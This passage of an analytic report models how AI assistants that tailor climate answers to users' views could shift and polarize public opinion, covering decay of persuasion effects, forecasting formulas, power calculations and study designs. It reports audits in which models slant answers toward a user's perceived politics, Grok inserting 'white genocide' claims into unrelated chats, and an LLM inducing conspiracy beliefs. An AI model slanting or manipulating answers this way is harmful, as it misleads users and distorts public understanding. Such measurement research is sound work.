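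The message raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.74 SD when people saw the petition immediately afterward, 0.38 SD after 8 days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. The drop over the first 8 days implies a half-life of less than 9 days. At that rate, only 0.07 SD would have been left after 29 days, a quarter of the measured effect.

The social media experiment has more measurements than any of the AI trials above, but it can't settle the question. The table compares its results with an exponential curve through the first two points and a flat line at the average of the six follow-ups. The last column shows how much less people agreed that scientists consider social media harmful. All figures are in standard deviations.

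| Weeks later | Measured effect | Exponential | Flat line | Belief about scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | – | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 0.065 |

Each measured effect has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, so both the curve and the flat line fit the data. Distinguishing between them would take a larger experiment or a much later survey, when their predictions would differ more.

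### Specific beliefs and general attitudes

In the two climate trials, Czarnek's team asked about the reservation that the conversation had addressed, while Hornsey's team measured general skepticism. A person might remember why volcanoes can't explain recent warming and still go back to distrusting climate science in general.

The social media results offer some support for this. After eight weeks, 56% of the effect on the belief about scientists remained, compared with 35% of the effect on the whole index. Climate surveys also routinely ask how much scientists agree, so a slanted answer about what scientists think could have unusually lasting effects. But the belief about scientists was one of five survey items, and the difference in retention could easily be due to chance.

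A general effect can also last, as one did in the conspiracy trial. The conversations also reduced belief in other conspiracy theories that participants had accepted beforehand, by about 6.1 points more than in the control group, and the difference was still 5.3 points two months later.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that the effect they found lasted because people thought carefully about the evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contained about 37 checkable claims each and still lost 86% of their effect. Perhaps conspiracy believers had rarely heard a good rebuttal and heard few new arguments for the theory afterwards, while voters keep hearing both sides of a policy debate. Nobody has tested this by giving the two groups comparable conversations and following them for the same length of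 time.

### Forgetting and boosters

Maertens and colleagues found that how much people remembered of an inoculation best predicted how long its effect lasted. Motivation to resist misinformation played only a minor part. Some people in the climate experiment received the message again after about 8 days, as a booster. At 29 days, the effect on perceived scientific agreement was 0.48 SD for them and 0.28 SD for those who had read it once. That difference was not statistically significant, though the booster clearly improved memory of the message.

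This gives a rough check on the build-up formula. At 29 days, the first message had an effect of 0.28 SD. The second message, the booster, was about 21 days old by then, and the single-message results suggest an effect of about 0.31 SD at that age. If the two effects added fully, the total would be 0.59 SD. The measured total was 0.48 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.66, which is consistent with both full addition and a much smaller gain from the booster. A ceiling may also have limited the booster's effect, since people who saw the petition right after the message already estimated scientific agreement at 92%.

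Boosters don't always help. In the same series of studies, a game that taught people to recognize misinformation techniques had an effect of 0.78 SD immediately and 0.24 SD nine days later, and a second game produced no clear effect after 29 days.

### Opposing messages

A change can also fade because people hear the other side. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tested this in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, a four-wave panel study with 2,898 Americans in the last wave. People first read an accurate article about climate science. In the second and third waves, some read another science article while others read a skeptical opinion piece.

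Wood told Michigan Public (2022) that the science article made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action. But the gains faded with time, and Porter told GW Today that skeptical articles "all but eliminated" them. The study's findings can explain why people remain misinformed even though individual articles make their beliefs more accurate.

An opposing message can also cancel an effect immediately. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by about 20 points. When people also saw a message disputing the consensus, the gain disappeared. The disputing message alone lowered perceived agreement by 9 points.

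Accurate messages can also undo false ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a corrective conversation reversed the conspiracy beliefs an AI had just induced. A slanted climate answer might therefore do little lasting harm to someone who later reads accurate coverage or gets a standard answer from another assistant.

Retention thus depends partly on what people hear afterwards, and this differs between segments. A Dismissive person who accepts part of an accurate answer may soon hear skeptical arguments from friends or favorite news sources. Those sources would dispute a slanted answer less, so its effect could last longer than one would expect from the 36% figure. No trial has measured this, but a forecaster could allow for it by giving the Dismissive a higher plateau for slanted answers than for accurate ones.

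### Answers that please the researcher

Right after a persuasive conversation, people may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Some of the early fading may be this effect wearing off rather than opinions changing back. Suppose the effect accounts for 30% of the immediate shift and is gone a month later. The real shift was then 70% of the measured one, and a measured retention of 36% would mean that 0.36 ÷ 0.70, or 51%, of the real shift remained.

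*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that demand effects can't easily explain a difference that lasts five to ten months. However, people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent, which would make an effect look longer-lasting than it is.

The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a hint of how the effect changes over the first few days when no openly persuasive conversation comes just before the survey. The effect was 0.122 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening on the day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the past week. The effect seems to fade quickly, but people's groups depended on what they had chatted about.

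### People who don't come back

Follow-ups measure only the people who answer them. If those who changed their minds are more willing to return, the share of the change that lasts will look too high. If people who changed their minds but felt manipulated stay away, it could look too low.

Even when Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect was 12.7 points. In the social media experiment, response rates in the two groups never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points. That is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have dropped out of each group.

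High dropout can make it hard to estimate how long an effect lasts. Suppose 40% of participants miss a one-month follow-up, and the other 60% retain 36% of the effect. If the missing people retained none of it, overall retention would be 0.60 × 0.36, or 22%. If they retained all of it, the figure would be 62%. Assuming exponential decay, the half-life could be anywhere from 14 to 43 days.

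## Combining the parts into a population forecast

A forecaster can estimate the long-run effect of tailored answers on a whole population from the size of each segment, how often its members ask, how far one tailored conversation shifts their opinions, and how quickly that shift fades.

### The formula

long-run shift = sum over all segments of [population share × exposure rate × effect per conversation] ÷ decay rate

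The population share is the fraction of adults in a segment. The exposure rate is the segment's climate conversations per adult per month, counting people who never use an assistant as zero. The effect per conversation is how far a tailored answer moves someone compared with a uniform one, and is positive when the movement is toward the science. The decay rate is how fast the remaining effect fades.

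The division comes from a balance. New conversations add exposure rate × effect to a segment's opinion each month, and fading removes decay rate × current shift. The shift stops growing when the two are equal:

decay rate × shift = exposure rate × effect per conversation

The time units have to match. The exposure estimate was 0.049 conversations per adult per month, but the decay rate from the climate trials was 0.034 a day, or 1.02 per 30-day month. (A rate above 1 doesn't mean that everything is gone within a month. It applies continuously to a shrinking remainder, so 36% is left after 30 days.) If one conversation moves everyone by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the long-run shift is:

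0.049 × 5 ÷ 1.02 = 0.24 points

Dividing by 0.034 instead would give 7.2 points, which is 30 times too large.

Opinion gets 95% of the way to the new level in about 88 days, so the "long run" here is about three months. The 5 points are a high-end figure. The social media experiment gave a rough estimate of 1 point for a Dismissive person, which would produce a shift of 0.05.

The formula assumes that effects fade away completely and that repeated effects add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) says researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media decay and accumulate, and it examines both ideas.

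A forecast can be several times too high if it uses an effect measured in a different kind of conversation from the one being forecast. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations. If a forecaster had assumed that each of these had the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation, and that effects decayed at a rate of 0.034 a day, the formula would have predicted a shift of about 0.19 SD by the end. The measured effect was 0.034 SD.

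Even in a well-matched trial, participants help shape the conversations they have. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment therefore identifies the effect of assigning someone to a type of conversation, but not, without further assumptions, the effect of the conversation that follows. In its example, researchers assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot, but the two have different conversations. Likewise, a skeptic who argues for ten minutes receives a different treatment from one who reads a single answer.

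### Weighting the segments

Adding up the segments is a form of poststratification, which means estimating an effect within each group and then weighting the groups by their true size. The weighting matters because the mix of people in a trial rarely matches the country's. Suppose tailored answers move the Alarmed and Concerned up by 5 points, don't move the Cautious, and move everyone else down by 5 points. If a trial's participants were 70% Alarmed or Concerned, 15% Cautious and 15% other segments, the average effect in the trial would be 2.75 points. With the 2024 segment sizes (54%, 18% and 28%), it would be 1.3 points.

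Weighting can't fix a poor estimate for a small segment, so researchers often use a multilevel model, which pulls noisy group estimates toward the overall average. Suppose a trial finds an effect of −5 points among the Dismissive with a standard error of 4, the overall average is +1, and true effects differ between segments with an SD of 3. The model gives the segment's own result a weight of 3² ÷ (3² + 4²), or 36%, and its estimate becomes −1.2. That is usually a better guess than −5. But if tailoring pushes segments in opposite directions, a small trial analyzed this way will make them look more alike than they are.

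### When tailoring pushes people apart

The same three groups give a polarizing version of the forecast. With the exposure and decay rates from before, the Alarmed and Concerned end up 0.24 points higher and the Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive 0.24 points lower. The effects on the average and the gap are:

average: 0.54 × 0.24 − 0.28 × 0.24 = 0.06 points

gap between the two outer groups: 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 points

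The gap widens eight times as much as the average rises. The average rises only because the Alarmed and Concerned outnumber the other group.

A 5-point increase among the Alarmed may be unrealistic. In 2008, 88% of them already said humans cause warming, so the increase would require persuading 5 of every 12 who didn't, or 42%. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, calculates persuasion rates this way, dividing an effect by the share of people who didn't already agree.

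The next table uses smaller effects and different exposure rates. The effects are the slants from the invented audit of three models, multiplied by 0.84 opinion points (0.028 SD) per point of slant. The exposure rates are also invented and assume that the Alarmed and Dismissive ask most, but they average 0.049. The groups' shares are from 2024, except those of the last three groups, which divide the remaining 28% in their 2008 proportions.

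| Segment | Share | Conversations per adult per month | Effect of one conversation (points) | Long-run shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 26% | 0.080 | +0.34 | +0.026 |
| Concerned | 28% | 0.045 | +0.17 | +0.007 |
| Cautious | 18% | 0.030 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Disengaged | 11% | 0.010 | −0.04 | 0.000 |
| Doubtful | 10% | 0.035 | −0.69 | −0.024 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 0.080 | −1.03 | −0.081 |

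The average rises by less than 0.001 points, while the gap between the Alarmed and the Dismissive widens by 0.11. If every segment asked equally often, the average would fall by about 0.001, so the direction of the change depends on how often each segment asks.

The people who ask AI the most questions may not be the hardest to persuade. Velez and colleagues found larger effects among people who had previously used their platform the most, although most differences between subgroups could have been due to chance.

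Giving everyone the same answers might also polarize people. The Harvard Chan School describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about human-caused climate change and ways to limit it. People biased in favor of scientific authority became more likely to support action, while those biased against it became less likely to, and found the messages harder to understand and more exhausting to read. If assistants' answers work the same way, accurate tailoring could narrow the gap between these groups.

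### A few frequent askers or many occasional ones

In the formula, only the total number of conversations counts, not who has them. With saturation, who has them matters too.

Suppose tailored answers can move someone by at most 10 points, and each conversation's effect shrinks in proportion to the room left. The balance becomes:

decay rate × shift = exposure rate × effect × (1 − shift ÷ maximum)

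Solving this for the shift gives:

shift = linear shift ÷ (1 + linear shift ÷ maximum)

The table spreads the same 0.049 conversations per adult in three ways, with an initial effect of 5 points.

| Who asks | Shift per asker, linear | Population average, linear | Shift per asker, with a maximum | Population average, with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of adults, once every 10 months | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
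| 4.9% of adults, once a month | 4.9 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.49% of adults, 10 times a month | 49 | 0.24 | 8.3 | 0.04 |

The two versions give nearly the same average when half of adults ask occasionally, but the linear average is about six times as high as the other when all the questions come from one adult in 200.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Every input is uncertain, so a forecaster should give a range. The usual method is a simulation in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, applies the formula, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results is the forecast range. To see which input adds the most uncertainty, the forecaster fixes one input at a time and checks how much the range narrows.

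This formula only multiplies and divides, so a forecaster can also work out the result by hand. The example below forecasts how far a skeptical segment moves away from the science. It treats each input's low and high values as the ends of a 90% range, with the ratio of high to middle equal to the ratio of middle to low, and assumes that the inputs vary independently. The ranges are judgments based on the earlier evidence. The share of adults who use chatbots is fixed at 49% because that figure is well measured.

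| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user per month | 10 | 20 | 40 | 11% |
| Share touching on climate | 0.15% | 0.39% | 1% | 21% |
| Share of those in which the assistant has information about the user | 20% | 40% | 80% | 11% |
| Difference in the answer (stance points) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4 | 39% |
| Opinion change per stance point | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 11% |
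| Half-life of the effect | 14 days | 25 days | 43 days | 7% |

Each input's share is the square of log(high ÷ low), divided by the sum of those squares for all six inputs. The middle forecast is a shift of about 0.02 points, with a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.13. The high-case forecast of 0.24 points is higher than about 98% of possible results.

The middle value for the climate share may still be too high. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 3.3% to 3.9% of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS as political. Liu, Xie and Jiang's counts imply that climate makes up about 0.15% of conversations in the same two collections. That is roughly one climate conversation for every 24 political ones. If that ratio held for the 5.75% of Claude conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues, climate would make up about 0.24% of all Claude conversations. This is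 only a rough check, because the studies define politics differently.

The difference in the answer contributes most to the uncertainty, and the two exposure inputs together contribute 32%. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* compares individual pieces of content and argues that some reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content but are rarely that much more persuasive. The forecast covers a single subject across a whole country, where exposure varies less and so contributes less to the uncertainty.

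Models seem to differ more in how much they tailor their answers than in how well they persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told four models to argue for an immigration policy. Support rose by 18.8 percentage points with Grok 4, the least persuasive, and by 22.4 with Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive. Audits of tailoring, by contrast, have found anything from almost no difference between personas to a complete change of message.

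### If part of the effect never fades

The simulation assumes exponential decay, so it leaves out what may be the largest uncertainty. On the two plateau curves, the shift never levels off, so the forecaster has to choose an end date and replace 1 ÷ decay rate with the area under the retention curve up to that date:

shift at the end date = exposure rate × effect per conversation × area under the retention curve

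The area is in months. For exponential decay, it levels off at 0.98. For the low-plateau curve, on which 14% of the effect never fades, the area over five years is:

0.14 × 60 + 0.86 ÷ (0.045 × 30) = 9.0 months

On the high-plateau curve, where 36% of the effect is permanent, five years of use adds up to 21.7 months of full effect. The upper-case shift of 0.24 points therefore grows over five years to 2.2 points on the low plateau and 5.3 on the high one. With the middle values from the simulation, the low plateau gives about 0.13 points instead of 0.02. These figures assume constant use and no saturation.

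The input that adds the most uncertainty therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast is for. If the three decay curves are equally likely, their shape accounts for about a fifth of the uncertainty after one year, less than the difference in the answer does, and about half after five years. An audit would improve a forecast for next year the most, while a forecast for 2031 would gain more from a trial that follows people for a year or longer.

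### One model, millions of users

People who use the same model share its slant, so averaging over the population doesn't remove it. If everyone has the same 5-point error, the average is also off by 5 points. Random errors of that size that were independent from one user to the next would almost cancel out, leaving an average error of about 5 ÷ √10,000,000, or 0.0016 points, across 10 million people.

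In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A simulation has to allow for such events by drawing one slant for each model and applying it to all that model's users. If models' slants vary independently with the same SD, the SD for the population is:

population SD = SD of one model × √(sum of squared market shares)

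If three models have market shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the population standard deviation is 0.68 times that of a single model. With ten models of equal share, it would be 0.32 times.

The models' slants probably aren't independent, though. All 13 models in the study by Fu and colleagues shifted toward the politics they associated with the user. When every model leans the same way, more competition between them does little to reduce the risk.

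### What people would have read instead

Someone who doesn't ask an assistant may read a newspaper, search the web or do nothing. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that researchers should measure the effects of chatbot use on people and society against whatever people would otherwise have been doing. The choice of comparison can change the estimated effect substantially. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, the personalized chatbot's advantage over web search in teaching people which actions cut emissions was about 30% smaller than its advantage over doing nothing.

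In this forecast, people have an assistant in both scenarios, but its answers could affect whether they keep using it. Suppose uniform answers move Doubtful people up by 1 point and tailored answers don't move them, so the effect of tailoring is −1. Now suppose 30% of those who get uniform answers dislike them and turn to skeptical websites, which move them down by 1 point. The average under uniform answers falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so the effect of tailoring is only −0.4.

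Tailoring could also increase exposure, because people who like the answers may ask more often. The formula would capture this only if the tailored and uniform scenarios had separate exposure rates.

### Talk between users and non-users

About half of US adults don't use chatbots, but they talk to people who do, and the effect depends on who talks to whom. In the polarizing example, suppose everyone also takes on a fifth of the average shift among the people they talk to. If people talk only within their own group, each outer group moves by 0.24 × 1.2 = 0.29 points, and the gap widens by 0.58 points instead of 0.48. If the two outer groups talked only to each other, each would move by 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.19 points, and the gap would widen by 0.38.

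Real conversations lie between these extremes, probably closer to the first because friends and relatives often share political views. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, since none of the trials described so far measured how much of a chatbot's effect people pass on.

### Use and persuasiveness are both growing

If exposure keeps growing at a constant rate, the shift at any moment is:

shift = current exposure rate × effect per conversation ÷ (decay rate + growth rate)

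Even if use doubled every year, it would grow at a rate of 0.0019 a day, against a decay rate of 0.034. The shift in opinion would be about 5% below the level for current use, so with fast decay the forecaster can put each year's exposure into the original formula. Three doublings would raise the shift in the upper case from 0.24 to 1.9 points. Most of that growth in use would have to come from people asking more often, because the share of adults who use chatbots can only about double.

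However, exposure during a small event can be a poor guide to exposure during a large one, such as a major climate disaster. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used the rise in political queries during the May primaries to predict that they would reach about 0.7% of Claude queries in November. On Election Day, Anthropic counted more than 5% of queries as being about elections or voting. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers a month and the other a single day, and the analyses define their subjects differently.

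The effect of a conversation may be growing too. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the models they tested in August 2025 raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with about 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar experiment in December 2024. Part of the difference may come from length, since the median chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in the later experiment and 258 in the earlier one.

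### How others have combined reach and persuasion

The closest precedent is Chen and colleagues' framework, which estimates what it would cost a campaign to win one voter with a chatbot or video ads. It multiplies the effect of a message by the share of people the message would reach. Their forecast is simpler than the one here because it covers a single conversation and has no opinion segments.

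The effect comes from the researchers' own survey experiment on immigration. Support rose by about 13 percentage points right after the chatbot conversation or the video, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. Those figures imply that 38% of the effect remained, but on the five-point scale, 57% of the chatbot's effect did. A forecaster should therefore take the effect and its decay from the same measure.

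For ads, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect would be outside a survey. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used 1%, which turned 5 percentage points into 0.05. At $50 per 1,000 views, the cost per persuaded voter was:

($50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.0005 = $100

The chatbot estimate uses the full 5-point effect and includes the cost of recruiting people to chat. Ads on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With computing costs, that was $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering each participant $1 lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48.

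The comparison depends heavily on the discount for ads. At the experts' median of 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than any chatbot method. If the same 14% applied to chatbots, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $340 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the full effect may overstate what chatbots can do, because Prolific participants engaged more than people who came through the Meta ads.

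Reach was the bigger obstacle, because fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the ad to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of those adults.

*Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (MIT Sloan, 2024) describes a similar calculation for contested science. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested how 130 headlines about Covid-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

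Content flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation reduced vaccination intentions the most per view, but it received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical content reduced intentions 46 times as much in total. A climate forecast that counted only false answers could similarly miss much of the effect, because accurate but slanted answers, like the rancher's four paragraphs on natural cycles, may be far more common.

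## Testing a forecast against surveys and experiments

The high-case forecast was a shift of 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, far too small for a national survey to detect. The percentages that Yale and George Mason researchers report have a margin of error of about 3 points. An average score is a little more precise, but with a standard deviation of 30, a sample of 1,000 still gives a margin of about 1.9 points, nearly eight times the forecast. A forecaster therefore has to test the forecast in parts, or on people in whom the effect should be larger.

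### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually plan for 80%. To compare two equal groups, they need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For the high-case forecast:

2 × 2.8² × 30² ÷ 0.24² = about 245,000 people per group

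Asking everyone the same question before the study reduces this number, because people's earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the researcher multiplies the number by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36% of its original value.

| Effect to detect | People per group | With a baseline answer correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
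| 0.24 points | 245,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 point | 14,000 | 5,100 |
| 5 points | 565 | 200 |

Because the formula squares the effect, a study needs many more people when only some of them ask about climate. Suppose tailored answers move those who ask by 5 points, but only one person in ten asks. The group average then moves by 0.5 points, and the study needs 56,000 people per group instead of 565.

Studying only people who ask is much cheaper, but a researcher can't simply exclude everyone else after the experiment. Tailoring might affect who keeps asking, so the people left in the two groups might no longer be comparable. *The Washington Post* avoided this problem in a 2024 test of an AI search feature by assigning readers at their first search to either ordinary results or results with an AI answer on top, according to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026). All 37,561 readers in the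 analysis had therefore searched at least once. An assistant could likewise assign users to a group the first time they ask about climate.

In the *Post*'s test, the share of readers assigned to AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before they searched. If a company likewise assigned more people to tailored climate answers during a heat wave, worry about the heat could be mistaken for an effect of tailoring. Keeping the share constant would prevent this.

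### Turning personalization off for a random group

The cleanest test would randomly split users into two groups and let the assistant use stored information about them in climate answers for only one group. The difference in the groups' later opinions would be the intent-to-treat effect of using that information. This effect would exclude tailoring to cues in the conversation itself, because the assistant would see those cues in both groups. Switching off memory for all topics would be a worse test, because users would also lose features they like and might move to another assistant.

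No published study appears to have run this kind of test on climate beliefs, but researchers have developed most of the methods it would need. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined automated labels for over 3 million conversations, surveys of more than 4,000 users and a 28-day trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. The trial measured loneliness and dependence, but a company could use the same design to measure climate beliefs. It would need many more participants, because the high-case forecast is only 0.008 SD. Akbulut and colleagues designed their five-day trial, which compared assistants with and without personal information, to detect effects of 0.30 SD.

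In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 2,895 people were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and researchers used a browser extension to block 36 assistant services for those assigned to do so. A similar experiment on climate would show how access to AI affects opinion, but it couldn't isolate the effect of tailoring because it would remove accurate answers along with slanted ones.

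A test that switches a feature off can also miss an effect the feature has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Scimex notes in *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* that earlier switch-off experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect but could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views.

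For climate, the severity of this problem depends on whether the effects of conversations fade completely. On the low-plateau decay curve, 14% of each conversation's effect never fades. After five years of steady use, that part makes up 93% of the total shift, so turning tailoring off would reverse only 7% of it. If effects fade completely, a test that turns tailoring off would work within about three months. To avoid depending on either assumption, a company could run the test on new users, whose assistants have not yet stored anything about them.

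### Panels with donated chat logs

Researchers outside the companies could combine a panel study with donated chat logs to see who asked about climate, what the assistant told them and whether their opinion changed afterwards. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their right under European law to obtain their data, which was detailed enough for this and included the time of each message and the model that answered it. That study surveyed people only after they donated, mainly about how they used chatbots, so it can't show changes in opinion.

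The main problem is that people who donate their chat histories may differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on a study in which 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their ChatGPT histories. For the follow-up, the researchers had histories from 425 of them, 15% of the original participants. If Dismissive people were 80% as likely as others to complete each of two such steps, their share would fall from 7% of the panel to less than 5%.

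People who donate their chat logs can also differ from those who don't in less obvious ways. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate if they were single or had used chatbots for longer, and less likely if their well-being was higher. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction is most convincing when some factor affects donation but not the outcome. In a climate panel, researchers could create such a factor by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30 for their logs.

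Climate conversations would also be rare. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 donated conversations from 1,252 users. Even if 0.5% of those conversations were about climate, there would be fewer than one per user on average.

A panel could still measure tailoring in people who never ask about climate by giving them a question to ask. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT users checked that memory was on and then pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts. Climate panelists could ask the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary one without memory. Repeating both chats would show how much of the difference came from stored information rather than chance. Panelists should do this only after the last opinion survey, because the answers could change their views.

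Surveying the same people repeatedly removes the influence of lasting differences between them, such as party or education, but not of things that change between surveys. Someone whose street floods may become more worried about climate change and also ask an assistant about flood risk. The survey data would then show a climate conversation followed by more worry, even if the assistant's answer had no effect. Some people would also appear to switch segments because they filled in the survey carelessly.

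### Model updates, bans and outages

Companies sometimes change an assistant's answers for all its users at once. A researcher could then compare how opinion changed among those users and among people who use other assistants:

effect = change among users of the updated assistant − change among other users

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the two groups and the influence of events that affect both equally. It assumes that without the update, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both groups. It also needs a large sample, because all four averages have sampling error. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 28,000 people in each group at each survey if the researcher questioned new people each time.

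The researcher also has to know what the update changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July about abortion, using the same personas. The average stance score of answers to a strongly liberal user fell from 9.24 to 4.41, while answers to a moderately liberal user averaged 5.05 both times. But the February test didn't include questions asked without a persona, so the paper can't show how much Grok's standard answer changed. Grok also declined to answer often, which left only 34 scored answers to the strongly liberal user in February and 44 in July.

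Some researchers look for a sudden jump at the moment of an event, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* did for the 2024 US election. Political messages to chatbots from the US became more opinionated and extreme just after the Associated Press called the race, while messages from other countries did not. The paper warns against using chat logs to measure attitudes, since most political prompts don't express a position.

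A model update probably wouldn't cause such a jump in climate opinion. In the central exposure estimate, adults average 0.049 climate conversations a month, so only about 1% would ask about climate in the first week after an update. A researcher who compared the week before with the week after would find almost no change in opinion, even if the new answers were very persuasive.

A ban or an outage stops the conversations entirely. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian users released less software in the first two business days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity, but notes that some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks. If 30% did, the measured effect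 would be 70% of the effect on people who lost access.

Opinion responds to a ban or an outage more slowly than programming does. Suppose an assistant's answers keep average opinion 0.24 points from where it would otherwise be, and this effect fades with a half-life of 20 days once people lose access. A four-week ban would then move opinion back by about 0.15 points, and a one-day outage by less than 0.01. No published study appears to have used a ban, an outage or a model update to measure a change in opinion.

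### Why users of different assistants differ anyway

A survey could ask people which assistant they use and what they believe about climate. No one seems to have published such a comparison, and its results would be easy to misread.

People's politics may affect which assistant they choose. In the Pew survey described by the National Center for Science Education, three-quarters of Democrats and Democratic leaners attributed climate change to human activity, but only 21% of Republicans and Republican leaners did. If one assistant's users were 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, and another's were the reverse, about 53% of the first group and 43% of the second would attribute climate change to human activity. That is a difference of nearly 11 points, even if neither assistant had changed anyone's mind.

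Adjusting for party would remove most of this difference, but if 3% of it remained, that would still be 0.3 points. Age creates a similar problem within a party. Younger Republicans are more likely than older ones to accept that humans are causing climate change, and younger people use chatbots more. Republicans who use chatbots would therefore be more likely to accept this than those who don't, even if chatbots had no effect on their views.

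People's existing beliefs can also affect how they use AI. With the invented exposure rates used earlier, the Alarmed make up 26% of adults but have 42% of the climate conversations. A researcher who surveyed people after such conversations would find them unusually worried, but many would have asked because they were already worried. Likewise, skeptics who dislike ChatGPT's answers might switch to Grok, and Grok users would then be more skeptical in a survey.

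Cause is also hard to establish in research on search engines. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The researchers say they can't tell whether the summaries caused this difference. Google may show summaries mainly for questions with short answers, and people would be less likely to click a result for those anyway.

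### Simulated respondents

A cheaper approach is to have a language model answer as if it were a survey respondent. Models can estimate some current opinions reasonably well but are much less reliable at predicting how opinions change.

The six models in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* made concerned and unconcerned groups look too similar. Given only the demographic profiles of 978 real respondents, the models answered 20 climate questions with 27.9% less variance than the respondents did. A forecaster who used simulated answers to measure the opinion gap would therefore start with a gap that was too small. A researcher who used them to plan an experiment could also recruit too few people. With 27.9% less variance, the power formula would give 407 people per group for a 5-point effect instead of 565, and the real power would be about 66%.

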